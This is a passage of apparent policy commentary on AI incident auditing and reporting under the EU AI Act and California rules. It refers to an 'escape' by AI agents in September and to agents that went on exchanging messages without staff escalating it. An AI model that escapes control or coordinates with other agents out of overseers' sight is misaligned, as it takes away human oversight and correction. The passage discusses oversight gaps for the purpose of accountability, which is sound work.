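An audit requirement would help, but less than it might seem, because auditors compare what a company does with the rules it is supposed to follow. An auditor could apply the 30-minute rule to the September escape and find a gap of two hours. But in June OpenAI had not yet defined which behaviours staff must escalate, so an auditor might have found every procedure in order while the agents went on exchanging messages.

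The European approach would be stronger if it joined its two parts, so that a company reporting a serious incident also had to state whether anyone had warned of the danger, who received the warning and what that person decided. The European Commission could already ask for this, because the AI Act lets it request information from providers of general-purpose models. But under the code, as in California, incident reports go to officials and not to the public, so outsiders may never learn whether the Commission asked.
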